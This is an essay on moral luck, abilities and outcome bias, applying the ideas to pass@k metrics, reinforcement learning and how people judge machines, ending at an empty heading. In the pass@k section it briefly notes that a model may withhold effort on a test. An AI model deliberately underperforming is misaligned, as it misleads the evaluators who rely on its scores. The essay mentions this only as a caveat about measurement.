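A result can depend on chance and still be fully the agent's doing. A drunk driver who hits and kills a child has caused the death, even though the child ran into the road by chance. Another driver who is just as drunk might get home without meeting anyone. Nothing the two drivers did differently explains why one killed a child and the other did not. For P1, this difference in outcomes matters, not just whether the agent caused the result.

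Many people would still blame the driver who killed the child more severely. This seems to conflict with what philosophers call the control principle, which says that we can assess people morally only for what depends on factors under their control. The conflict is the problem of moral luck. According to *In Defense of Moral Luck*, it was not widely appreciated until Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams each published a paper on it in 1976. Nagel defines luck as a lack of control. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains, he distinguishes four kinds:

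- Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out. Two people may each try to commit murder, and only one of them succeeds.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. Leftow's example is that many Germans under the Nazis failed in their duty to resist. Other people might have failed too, but never faced the test.
- Constitutive luck is luck in what kind of person someone is. Nagel gives the example of an envious person whom others condemn for his envy even if he hides it and congratulates his rivals warmly.
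- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does.

The control principle is much harder to accept when we apply it to all four kinds of luck. Nobody fully controls their character, upbringing or circumstances, so the principle may imply that we can't assess anyone for anything. But someone can reject resultant luck without accepting that conclusion. The Howard-Snyders need to claim only that Jove's draw doesn't make him worse than Juno. They can still accept that a creator with a worse character would be a worse creator, even if it never chose that character.

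### Do results change what people deserve?

Leftow believes that resultant luck is real. The child's death is an evil, and the driver's inability to stop in time is no excuse, because he freely got himself into the condition that caused this inability. Leftow concludes that the driver deserves some blame he would not have deserved if the child had stayed on the pavement, though perhaps less than a murderer deserves.

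Yu lists Robert Adams and Michael Moore among the philosophers who accept moral luck and reject the control principle. Such philosophers might point out that we blame people for racist attitudes even when we think their upbringing did much to shape those attitudes. This is some evidence against the control principle, but it gives little direct support to resultant luck. A racist attitude belongs to the person who has it, whereas a child running into the road isn't part of the driver's character or choices. We could consistently blame people for the attitudes they grew up with and still treat the two drivers alike.

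Other philosophers, including Norvin Richards and Brian Rosebury, explain the appearance of moral luck in terms of evidence. We can't observe how careless a driver was, so we judge partly by what happened, and an accident suggests greater carelessness. On this view, the child's death gives us evidence about the driver but doesn't change what he deserves.

This explanation works well for real accidents, where we seldom know exactly how two drivers compare. It is less convincing for the imaginary pair, who are equally drunk and equally reckless by stipulation, so the accident can't be evidence of any difference between them. If the first driver still seems more blameworthy, the defender of the control principle has to say that we don't fully believe the drivers are alike, or that the child's death affects our feelings more than it should.

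Yu describes two truck drivers who both forget to have their brakes checked. If one of them kills a dog, it is fairly easy to accept that both deserve the same assessment. This is harder to accept if he kills a child, and harder still if he kills five children. Yu cites no experiment, but most readers will probably recognise the pattern.

The pattern doesn't settle the question, because someone who accepts resultant luck expects more blame for a worse result, and so does someone who thinks we are reacting to the horror of it. But it suggests that we should be careful with our reactions to the most terrible cases. The driver has no more control over whether a dog is in the road than over whether a child is. Someone who thinks that lack of control makes the drivers equally blameworthy when a dog dies, but not when a child dies, needs to explain why.

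Yu applies the same point to the two creators. The claim that Juno is no better than Jove sounds plausible partly because both worlds are good for everyone in them. If Jove's device had produced a world of misery and Juno's a happy one, Jove would seem more to blame. But Juno would have used the same device and risked the same misery, so it seems better to say that both acted terribly and Juno was lucky. Similarly, we can judge drunk driving harshly because it risks deaths, and just as harshly when the driver gets home safely.

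On a middle position, the first driver may be to blame for more things, because he has a death to answer for, without being more to blame than the second driver. This would explain why he should apologise to the parents and why a court might make him pay compensation, even though the two men were equally reckless.

The Howard-Snyders take no position on whether the driver who killed the child did a greater wrong, but they argue that even a greater wrong would not make him a worse person. If the police had caught the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer several years earlier, he would have killed fewer people, but he would not have been a better man. Leftow agrees that the two drunk drivers may have exactly the same vices, so neither Leftow nor the Howard-Snyders would infer from the accident alone that one driver has a worse character than the other. The dispute about resultant luck therefore matters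 mainly for whether a worse result makes an action worse.

Leftow gives a similar example about generosity. Two equally rich and generous men each put £1,000 in small notes into a bag for a friend in need, as an odd joke. One hands the bag over. The other, who has limited control over his limbs because of cerebral palsy, loses his grip, and the wind scatters the money before his friend can get any of it. Leftow says that the first man now has a better record of generous acts, though neither is more generous than the other. Under the control principle, the second man would not be blamed for losing his grip or for the wind, but he could still be blamed for putting loose notes in a bag when he could have sent the money through a bank. The first man made the same decision, and the fact that his friend received the money doesn't make it any wiser.

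## Whether the better outcome was within the agent's power

The man who lost £1,000 to the wind could have sent it through a bank. A better result was within his power, so his choice is open to criticism. In other cases it is harder to tell, because people who say that things "could have gone better" may mean any of three things:

- A better outcome was possible.
- The agent could have produced it.
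- The agent could have produced it reliably, or on purpose.

Suppose a farmer loses her crop to hail. The storm might have missed her field, so a better outcome was possible, but she could not have produced it. It is less obvious how an agent could be able to produce a result but unable to do so on purpose.

### Opening a safe by luck

In *Ability and possibility*, Schwarz (2020) discusses Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination, 448-961-5237. She can dial any number, including that one, yet most of us would say she can't open the safe.

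Schwarz thinks "can" has two meanings here. Maisy can open the safe "effectively", because she could decide to dial 448-961-5237, and that would open it. She can't open it "transparently", because she doesn't know which decision would open it.

The difference matters when we ask what Maisy should have done. Suppose that opening the safe would prevent a tragedy. She knows that dialing one of the numbers would prevent it, but not which one, and we wouldn't blame her for leaving the safe shut. Schwarz explains this by comparing two pieces of advice. Someone who knew the combination could sensibly tell her to dial it, but telling her only to open the safe would be useless because she wouldn't know how.

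A false belief doesn't always remove an ability in this way. Schwarz also describes Dotty, who wrongly believes that the only door to her room is locked. She can still open it, because she would know what to do if someone told her that she could. But if the room had three doors, only one of them unlocked, and trying a wrong door locked the unlocked one too, she could get out only by luck.

If Maisy dials at random, her chance of success is one in ten billion. Pruss (2010) considers someone who opens a combination lock by dialing at random. His success proves that he could open it effectively, which was never in doubt, but it is no evidence that he could open it on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes Alfred Mele's similar distinction. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the "simple" ability to do so, but "intentional" ability requires some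 control over the result.

The weaker kind of ability is very common in humans. Frances Howard-Snyder points out that she can't beat the chess champion Karpov, even though at least one series of moves she could make would beat him. Almost anyone who gets a poor result could have moved their hands in a way that led to a better one. If that were enough to make the better result an option, P1 would imply that nearly every disappointing outcome counts against somebody.

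An agent can reliably do something without being able to do it on purpose. In another of Schwarz's examples, Charley can reliably play the *Moonlight Sonata*, which is Eddie's favourite piece, but he doesn't know that it is. If someone asked him to play "Eddie's favourite piece", he would have to guess. By contrast, a good golfer who misses an easy putt knows what he is trying to do, and one miss doesn't show that he lacks the ability.

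Romy Jaster's "success view", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is that an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. This fits the golfer, who would sink most such putts, and it rules out Maisy, who would almost never open the safe. The view doesn't specify which situations are relevant or how high the proportion must be, and we would probably require a higher one from a surgeon than from a golfer.

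We also need to know whether the agent had the ability on the occasion in question. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve, but lacks what philosophers call the specific ability, because she can't serve now. Specific ability matters when we ask whether she could have acted better. How good a player she is depends on her general ability, so an evaluator can't learn anything about that from her failure to serve in this situation.

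### Professor Procrastinate

Sometimes an agent has the specific ability to produce the best result but would not use it. *Objective Consequentialism and Avoidable Imperfections* (van Someren Greve, 2012) quotes a well-known example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Someone asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Nobody could review it better and he isn't too busy, so the best result would be for him to accept and write the review. Nothing prevents him from writing it, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, and the book would get a very late review or none, which is the worst result. If he declines, the result is somewhere in between. Should he accept?

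Actualists say he should decline, because we should judge each action by what would actually happen if he did it. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him, and his future laziness does not excuse declining.

Possibilism looks worse when the stakes are higher. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, describe Alice, whose ex-partner has invited her to a wedding. She could go and stay sober, which would be best. But if she went, she would freely get drunk, drive home and kill three pedestrians. Possibilism still implies that she ought to accept. Possibilists usually reply that she also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she would get drunk.

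Actualism has the opposite problem. It lets people escape obligations by being disposed to behave badly. It could even require someone to murder five people because he would otherwise murder six, although he is able to murder nobody.

Van Someren Greve argues against actualism from the premise that an agent has most reason to bring about the best state of affairs he can. Declining the review doesn't do this, so Procrastinate doesn't have most reason to decline. But he ought to decline only if he has most reason to, so it is false that he ought to decline. The argument is valid, but an actualist can reject the first premise and say that Procrastinate's reasons depend on what he would do as well as on what he could do.

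Securitists take an intermediate position and ask what the agent can secure by a decision made now. If Procrastinate could make a firm plan today that would lead him to write the review, he should make that plan and accept. If no decision he could make today would get the review written, he should decline. This seems sensible because it holds him responsible for what his present choice controls.

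Cohen and Timmerman object that securitism can imply one obligation now and a conflicting one later. Suppose Alice stays at home instead, and no decision she makes today would lead her to work on the evening of the wedding. Securitism can then imply today that she should spend that evening playing video games. But when the evening comes, she can secure an evening's work by deciding to work, so securitism implies that she should do that instead. She is now supposed to ignore the original obligation, even though she has done nothing wrong in the meantime.

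Hybridism uses two kinds of "ought". Procrastinate has a moral obligation to accept and write the review. But since he would not write it, he has most practical reason to decline, because accepting and then not writing it would be worse. This distinction helps us judge him afterwards, since we often want to say both that he chose sensibly, given his habits, and that he should have done better. Someone could still object that it gives him two answers to one question.

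Suppose he declines, and a less expert reviewer writes a weaker review. All sides agree that he could have written a better one, so his conduct as a whole could have been better. Actualists and possibilists disagree about whether declining was a mistake, and his ability to write the better review doesn't settle that. Before applying P1, we have to say whether "the action" is one decision or everything he does that month.

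### Results that nobody can compare

Procrastinate's story assumes that there is a fact about what he would do if he accepted. Some philosophers doubt that such facts exist for free choices, and *Probabilism* offers a way to settle the dispute between actualists and possibilists that allows for an open future. Hájek's *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024) raises a similar doubt about outcomes that depend on chance.

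He argues against objective consequentialism, which says that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Suppose you help an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. Your visit to the pub never happened, so it has no consequences. We have to compare the consequences of helping her with those the visit would have had.

Suppose that if you had gone to the pub, someone would have tossed a coin after you arrived. It isn't true that the coin would have landed heads, because it might have landed tails, and it isn't true that it would have landed tails either. Hájek thinks both claims are false, while on Robert Stalnaker's rival theory they are indeterminate. Countless other chance events would have followed, such as which sperm fertilised which egg. Hájek concludes that there is no truth about how good the world would have been if you had gone.

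This difficulty remains even if determinism is true and the state of the world and the laws of nature fix everything that follows. There are many ways of going to the pub, and arriving a millisecond later might lead to a very different future. We could describe the visit more precisely, but you can't choose your arrival time to the millisecond, so the precise version isn't an option for you. Hájek calls this the problem of clumsiness. You would still face it if God told you which millisecond was best, whereas Maisy would need only to hear the combination.

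Some philosophers reply that there are facts about how untossed coins would have landed, although we can never know them. Hájek finds such facts mysterious. If you predict that a coin will land heads, the toss settles whether you were right, but nothing that happens settles how an untossed coin would have landed.

A consequentialist's best reply is to compare the actions' expected values instead of asking what would have happened. Hájek himself recommends this. Suppose a psychopath could connect a doomsday device to a fair coin. Doing so would give billions of people a 50% chance of dying. That is enough to explain why he shouldn't do it, even though it isn't true that they would die if he did, since the coin might land the harmless way.

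Probabilities are also much less sensitive to small details than results are. If you drop balls through a board full of pegs, nobody can predict where a particular ball will land. But if you drop them from further to the left, the whole pile moves to the left.

This reply gives up the simple idea that the best action is the one that would turn out best, and it needs probabilities for all the results that matter. Hájek thinks these probabilities are easy enough to come by, though he accepts that many cases have no clear answer. The reply seems worth accepting despite these drawbacks. It also supports the earlier suggestion that an agent's product should include how likely she made each result, but not which result occurred. When chance is involved, we can often truthfully say only that another action had a better chance of a good result.

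### One attempt or fifty

A language model that samples its answers is similar. Unless the software reuses the same random numbers, we can only say how likely another attempt was to succeed.

Evaluators report this probability as pass@1, the chance that a single sample passes the test. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* samples passes. If each sample succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

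pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

For *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 50, the chance that at least one sample is correct is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. On average, two or three of the 50 samples will be correct. But if nothing identifies the correct ones and the user picks a sample at random, her chance of getting a good answer is still 5%.

In practice nobody knows *p*. Chen, Tworek, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw *n* samples, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the number *c* that pass. They then estimate pass@*k* as

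1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* things from *a*. This is the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain at least one success. For example, if one sample out of ten passes, the estimate of pass@5 is 50%, because half of the possible groups of five include that sample.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much the result depends on which sample is selected. They gave a version of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% of them when it generated one sample per problem. When it generated 100, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%. For about a third of the problems, then, the model produced a correct program that this method did not select.

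A pass@50 of 92% means that 50 attempts will probably include a success. That is not enough to say the model can do the task in the sense we would mean if we said it of a colleague. With a pass@1 of 5%, the model "could" have succeeded on a particular attempt much as Maisy could have opened the safe, though with far better odds.

A reliable way of checking answers changes this. If Maisy's safe had a three-digit combination and she took five seconds to try each number, she could be sure of opening it in less than an hour and a half. She would know she had the right number because the safe would open. Good automated tests can similarly show whether a program works, and then the model and the tests together can do the task reliably, though it may take many attempts. This works only if the failed attempts do no harm, so an agent that makes 50 payments to get one right has not done its job.

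The value of *k* also matters, because sampling that never excludes unlikely tokens gives every possible text some chance of appearing. Pass@*k* therefore approaches 100% as *k* grows, even for an untrained model, provided that a correct answer fits within the length limit. Saying that a model could solve a problem "with enough attempts" tells us almost nothing unless we also say how many. However, a low score can understate a model's ability because the prompt was poor or the model withheld effort.

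### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

These measures are central to a dispute about how reinforcement learning improves language models. In the kind at issue, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable. The dispute is over whether this gives the model new abilities or only makes it succeed more often at problems it could already solve occasionally.

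In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) argued for the more modest view. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts (*k*) increased. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) led its trained version by about nine percentage points at *k* = 128.

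They also checked which problems each model could solve. They gave a smaller base model and its trained version 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Both models solved 63.3% of the problems at least once, only the base model solved another 13.3%, and neither solved the remaining 23.3%. The trained model solved no problem that the base model didn't also solve.

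Training can improve pass@1 and reduce pass@*k*. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on each attempt. After training, it always solves 80 of them and never solves the other 20. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 80%, but its pass@*k* is 80% for every *k*, so the base model's pass@*k* is higher from *k* = 16 onwards. Most users would prefer the trained model, but someone with a perfect checker and plenty of computing power might prefer the base model.

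A model can also get the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on problems it seldom solved. They found at least one correct answer with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school word problems, and for five of the six AIME problems they could classify. Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole result, but six problems is a small sample.

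Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to exclude lucky answers. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, with another language model judging the reasoning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model even at *k* = 1,024. This is a better test of whether a model can solve a problem by reasoning rather than luck, but it depends on how well the judge recognises faulty reasoning.

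Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, suggested that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. On some puzzles the starting model failed however many attempts it was given, while the trained model succeeded up to 100% of the time. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weak. On some mathematics problems that the starting model already handled well, pass@*k* at high *k* stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

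The two sides' results are compatible, because training can narrow the range of problems a model solves in one area and widen it in another. All of these models are small by current standards, so we can't infer from these experiments how much reinforcement learning has added to the strongest systems.

Whether training appears to create a new ability or make an existing success more frequent also depends on how many attempts the experimenter allows. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will solve the problem on 35% of single attempts. An experimenter who had seen the base model succeed would probably say that training had made an existing success more frequent.

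Now suppose the problem takes 20 steps. The base model solves it about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. The trained model succeeds 12% of the time. The same experimenter would say that training had added a new ability, although the improvement at each step was the same.

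## What the agent knew, and what an outcome is evidence of

Like Maisy with her safe, an agent may be able to bring about the best result without knowing which option would do it. The best-known example is from Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). A doctor can give a patient one of three drugs. Drug A would certainly relieve his illness but not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Suppose that a partial cure is worth 80, a complete cure 100 and death −1,000, and that B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

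| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

The doctor should clearly give drug A, but one of the other two drugs on her shelf would have cured the patient. In Schwarz's terms, she could cure him in the effective sense but not in the transparent sense, because she didn't know which drug would do it. So she made the right choice even though a better outcome was in her power.

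She would have to be more than about 98.2% sure that B is the cure before giving it became the better choice. If *p* is the probability that B is the cure, its expected value is 100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*), which exceeds 80 only above that threshold, so a hunch is not enough. But if she could find out for certain with a quick, harmless test, she could expect 100 instead of 80, and giving drug A without testing would be a poor choice.

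### Objective and subjective rightness

On the objective view, the right action is the one that would actually turn out best. If B is the cure, giving A was wrong, although nobody should blame the doctor. On the subjective view, the right action depends on the agent's information, and is usually the one with the highest expected value. On this view, giving A was right whichever drug was the cure.

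Advice provides perhaps the best argument for the objective view. Suppose that as the doctor reaches for drug A, a pharmacist who knows that B is the cure tells her that she should give B. What he says seems true and seems to correct her. A defender of the subjective view can reply that his words give her new information, and that B has the highest expected value once she has it. But the pharmacist seems to mean that B was already the right drug before he spoke, and that she hadn't realised it.

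The best argument for the subjective view is the drug case. The doctor knows that A is not the best drug. If the objective view is correct, she also knows that giving A is wrong and that giving one of the other two is right. A conscientious doctor who wanted above all to avoid acting wrongly would therefore reject A and choose between a cure and a poison. Defenders of the objective view can say that giving A is wrong but blameless, but this is hard to accept because we would blame her for doing anything else.

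One compromise is that we ought to do what is actually best, but ought to *try* to do what has the highest expected value. Both the pharmacist and the doctor can then be right, but if the doctor succeeds in doing what she ought to try to do, she will certainly not do what she ought to do.

People may use "should" in two senses, an objective one for advising someone who knows less than we do and a subjective one for assessing a choice that someone made with limited knowledge. We need the subjective sense to judge how well an agent decides. Suppose the doctor's colleague faces the same choice, gives B while knowing no more than she did, and cures his patient. He acted rightly and she acted wrongly in the objective sense, but if both keep choosing the same way, half of his patients will die and none of hers will.

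The subjective view should be refined to judge a choice by what the agent's evidence supported, which may differ from what the agent believed. If the colleague was certain, for no good reason, that B was the cure, then giving B had the highest expected value given his beliefs, but we would still think that he chose badly.

### Making an action better, or showing that it was

An outcome can bear on how good an action was in two ways. It may make the action better, as the objective view implies. On that view, giving B is right because the patient recovers. Or it may be evidence that the action was better for some other reason. For example, if a doctor's patients keep recovering, she probably knows what she is doing. Someone who holds the subjective view has to deny that outcomes make actions better, but can still use them as evidence.

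If an evaluator is watching one of the two AI agents that succeed at a task 70% and 60% of the time, and at first thinks each is equally likely, one success should raise her confidence that she is watching the stronger agent from 50% to 54%. One failure instead should lower it to 43%. In 200 such cases, she would expect to watch each agent 100 times and to see 70 successes from the stronger agent and 60 from the weaker one. The stronger agent would therefore produce 70 of the 130 successes, or 54%, and 30 of the 70 failures, or 43%.

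This is an application of Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in light of new evidence. In terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before it × (chance of the result from the stronger agent ÷ chance of the result from the weaker agent)

A success multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.17, and a failure multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75. Neither changes them much, so it would take many runs to tell these two agents apart.

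Now suppose the weaker agent succeeds only 1% of the time. One success multiplies the odds by 70, so the evaluator should be 99% confident that she is watching the stronger agent. A failure should lower her confidence only to 23%, because the stronger agent fails fairly often too. The same success is much better evidence than before because the two agents now differ much more in how often they succeed.

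What the evaluator already knows matters too. If earlier tests had made her 95% confident that this was the 70% agent and not the 60% one, a single failure should lower her confidence to 93%.

The same rule applies to the reckless colleague. If we know that he was guessing, we know his patient had a 50% chance of being cured, and the cure is no evidence that he chose well. But suppose we think he was equally likely to have guessed or to have secretly run a test that identified the cure. A cure was certain if he had run the test and 50% likely if he hadn't, so his success should make us 67% confident that he ran it. If the patient had died, we could be sure that he hadn't run it. An outcome can therefore be good evidence about a decision when we don't know what the decision was based on, but it is no evidence once we do.

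### Can a failed prediction show that the reasoning was bad?

Even when we know exactly what information someone had, we may be unsure which conclusion it supported. In *Rationality in Hindsight*, Bronfman asks whether the outcome can help us work that out. In his example, a fan tries to predict whether LeBron Jones, a fictional basketball star, will stay in Cleveland or move to Miami. The fan has read everything about the money, the teams and Jones's loyalties, and concludes that the evidence favours Cleveland, but Jones then announces that he is going to Miami.

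Bronfman argues that the announcement is some evidence that the fan misread the signs and that the rational prediction was Miami all along. He accepts that the fan may be right to reply that the evidence favoured Cleveland but was misleading.

Bronfman argues that claims about what the evidence supports make predictions, much as scientific hypotheses do. Suppose you have read all the laws that bear on a government ruling but don't trust your own legal reasoning. You should be more confident that the ruling is lawful if you assume that an expert who has read the same laws thinks so. Bronfman says that ideal reasoning deserves at least as much deference as an expert's. So we should be more confident that Jones will stay if we assume that the evidence supports his staying than if we assume that it doesn't. And an observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis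 is true than when it is false, as a fever is evidence of flu.

Bronfman argues that the outcome is evidence of how well the fan reasoned, even though what the evidence supported was already fixed when he made his prediction. He imagines two unlabelled lists of predictions based on the same evidence, one produced by good reasoning and the other by bad reasoning. If the predictions on one list keep coming true, we have reason to think that good reasoning produced it. That reason builds up gradually, so the outcome of even the first prediction on which the lists disagree must provide a little of it.

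Another objection is that it is unfair to criticise someone using information he couldn't have had. Bronfman compares this to a man who hates cherries telling a friend on a diet that she should have refused the cherry cake. His remark is unfair because he was never tempted, but it may still be true. Similarly, the critic knows the result, so he was never tested as the fan was, and he would do well to admit that he might have made the same mistake.

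Bronfman allows some exceptions. Suppose a liferaft is a little less likely to reach the shore when it is full. If the evidence supports confidence in the raft, everyone will climb in, which makes it less safe. But few predictions have this feature.

He doesn't try to measure how strong the evidence from an outcome is, and in cases like the fan's it seems to be weak. Suppose the fan was 80% sure that the evidence favoured Cleveland over Miami, and that the favoured result happens 60% of the time in cases like this. Miami then had a 40% chance if he had read the evidence correctly and a 60% chance if he hadn't. After the announcement, his confidence that he read it correctly should fall from 80% to 73%, which gives his critics only weak support.

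### Baron and Hershey's experiments

People seem to give much more weight to outcomes than this. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, set out to show that people use outcomes to judge decisions even when the outcomes offer no further evidence about decision quality. They recognised that an evaluator who doesn't know what a decision maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a clue, so they told participants everything relevant that the decision maker knew and varied the result.

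In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 ("clearly correct"). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

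Across all matched pairs, decisions with good results scored 0.70 higher. Each student rated both versions of a case, several places apart in the list, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably made the effect smaller. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether they ought to take the outcome into account, and seven said no, although all seven had done so.

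People reading a medical story may suspect that the physician knew more than they were told, so another of the experiments used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. The 40 participants rated a man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the safe $200 instead, participants rated his decision higher if they heard that the gamble would have lost, even though that result affected no one.

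Two of the experiments measured judgments of the person who made the decision. In one, Baron and Hershey asked 29 people to rate physicians' competence from 0 to 100, and told them that the physician did not perform the operation and had no information that the participants lacked. Even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, competence ratings were 3.4 points higher after good results. The effect was small, and 62% of the paired ratings were identical, but the outcome should have had no effect.

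The other experiment is harder to explain away. Students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. Half the cards in the ordinary deck were red, and nobody knew the proportion in the mystery deck. In two versions, the classmate drew from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. His first draw won in one version and lost in the other.

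Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck contains fewer red ones. So the classmate who lost had made the better decision. But after the wins, 13 students became more willing to let him choose for them again and one became less willing. After the losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

### A larger replication

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure or repeat an earlier answer. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. When the patient made the decision himself, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. These differences are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large.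 However, the study used a single story and had no group that rated the decision without hearing the result, so we can't tell how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them.

Most of these participants also said the outcome *should* count. The 44 who said it shouldn't still rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher when the operation succeeded, although with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

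This makes the result a little harder to interpret. Someone who holds the objective view could sensibly call the decision to perform a fatal operation incorrect without misjudging the physician's reasoning. But the objective view doesn't explain why Baron and Hershey's students preferred to trust their money to a classmate who had won, since someone who holds it has no more reason than anyone else to trust a lucky guesser with the next decision.

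### When to use an outcome

Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how predictable a result was once we know it. Someone who thinks the man's death was always likely will naturally think worse of the decision to operate. Baron and Hershey tried to exclude this effect by stating the probabilities. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch later reported in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that the two biases independently affect how people evaluate decisions, so a remedy for one might leave the other in place.

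Using an outcome to judge a decision is a bias if the outcome was equally likely whether the decision was good or bad, given everything else we know. This was true of the roulette gamble, because the wheel was fair, the odds were public, and the man had already made his choice. It is often not true in real life. A hospital that investigates a death, for example, seldom knows exactly what the surgeon had noticed about the patient, so the death can be a sign of carelessness.

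Bronfman's argument adds a further case in which an outcome is evidence about the quality of a decision. Even if we know everything the surgeon had noticed, we may be unsure how worried it should have made her, and the death can then be evidence about that. Baron and Hershey's claim that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality is therefore too strong as a general rule. In their experiments, though, a death can't be evidence about how worried the surgeon should have been, because the 8% risk was given.

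An outcome can also inform the next decision without showing whether the last one was good. A black card from the mystery deck is a reason to try the other deck, but it doesn't show that choosing the mystery deck was a mistake.

Even when an outcome is good evidence, people can give it too much weight. The evaluator is right to move from 50% to 54% after one success, but moving to 90% would be an overreaction. This kind of error can discourage good decisions. Suppose one suspicious entry in 20 turns out to be fraud, which is often enough to justify checking them all. A supervisor who marks auditors down whenever a check finds nothing will punish them for 19 good decisions out of 20, and they will soon stop checking.

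### How people judge machines

Do people make the same mistake about machines? In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) gave short stories to 5,904 people in the United States. Each participant read about either a person or a machine, and the stories were otherwise identical.

One set of stories resembles the drug case. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and a politician or an algorithm has to choose between saving half of them for certain and taking a 50% chance of saving everyone. Both choices save 5,000 people on average. When the decision maker took the risk and failed, participants liked the politician more than the algorithm and thought the politician's decision was more moral. When the decision maker chose the safe option, participants rated the politician and the algorithm almost the same.

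Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. The tsunami stories fit this only in part. When the gamble succeeded and everyone survived, participants still rated the politician much more highly than the algorithm for the same result. They seem to have disliked an algorithm gambling with people's lives, whether or not the gamble succeeded.

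The summary is based mainly on a statistical model of more than 27,000 responses. The model predicts how wrong people think an action is from how harmful and how intentional they think it is, all on scales from 0 to 1. For an unintentional action, going from no harm to extreme harm raises the predicted wrongness by 0.35 if a machine did it and 0.18 if a person did. For a fully intentional action, the increase is 0.65 for a machine and 0.70 for a person. Perceived intention therefore affects judgments of people more, but it affects judgments of machines too, so Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* overstates the result when it describes intent as "irrelevant" to how people judge machines.

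The model also has a weakness that Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge. Participants' ratings of harm and intention depended on whether the story was about a person or a machine. The harm ratings are opinions about the action, not records of what happened, so someone who distrusts algorithms might rate the same action as both more harmful and more wrong when a machine takes it. The tsunami stories are better evidence about outcomes because the result varied while the choice and the odds stayed the same.

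Some of the harsher treatment of machines might be reasonable. Most people can imagine why a politician would try to save everyone, but they have little idea how an algorithm reached its decision. The less we know about how a decision was made, the more we can learn from its result. A failure might also suggest the algorithm is defective. In the tsunami story, however, the stated 50% risk is enough to explain the failure.

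Another possible explanation is that people see less of a mind in a machine. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) designed a randomised experiment around this idea in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, varying how human-like the machines seemed. If people give a machine more credit for its intentions when it seems more human, evaluators have another bias to worry about, because seeming human is no evidence that a system decides well.

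### Language models as judges

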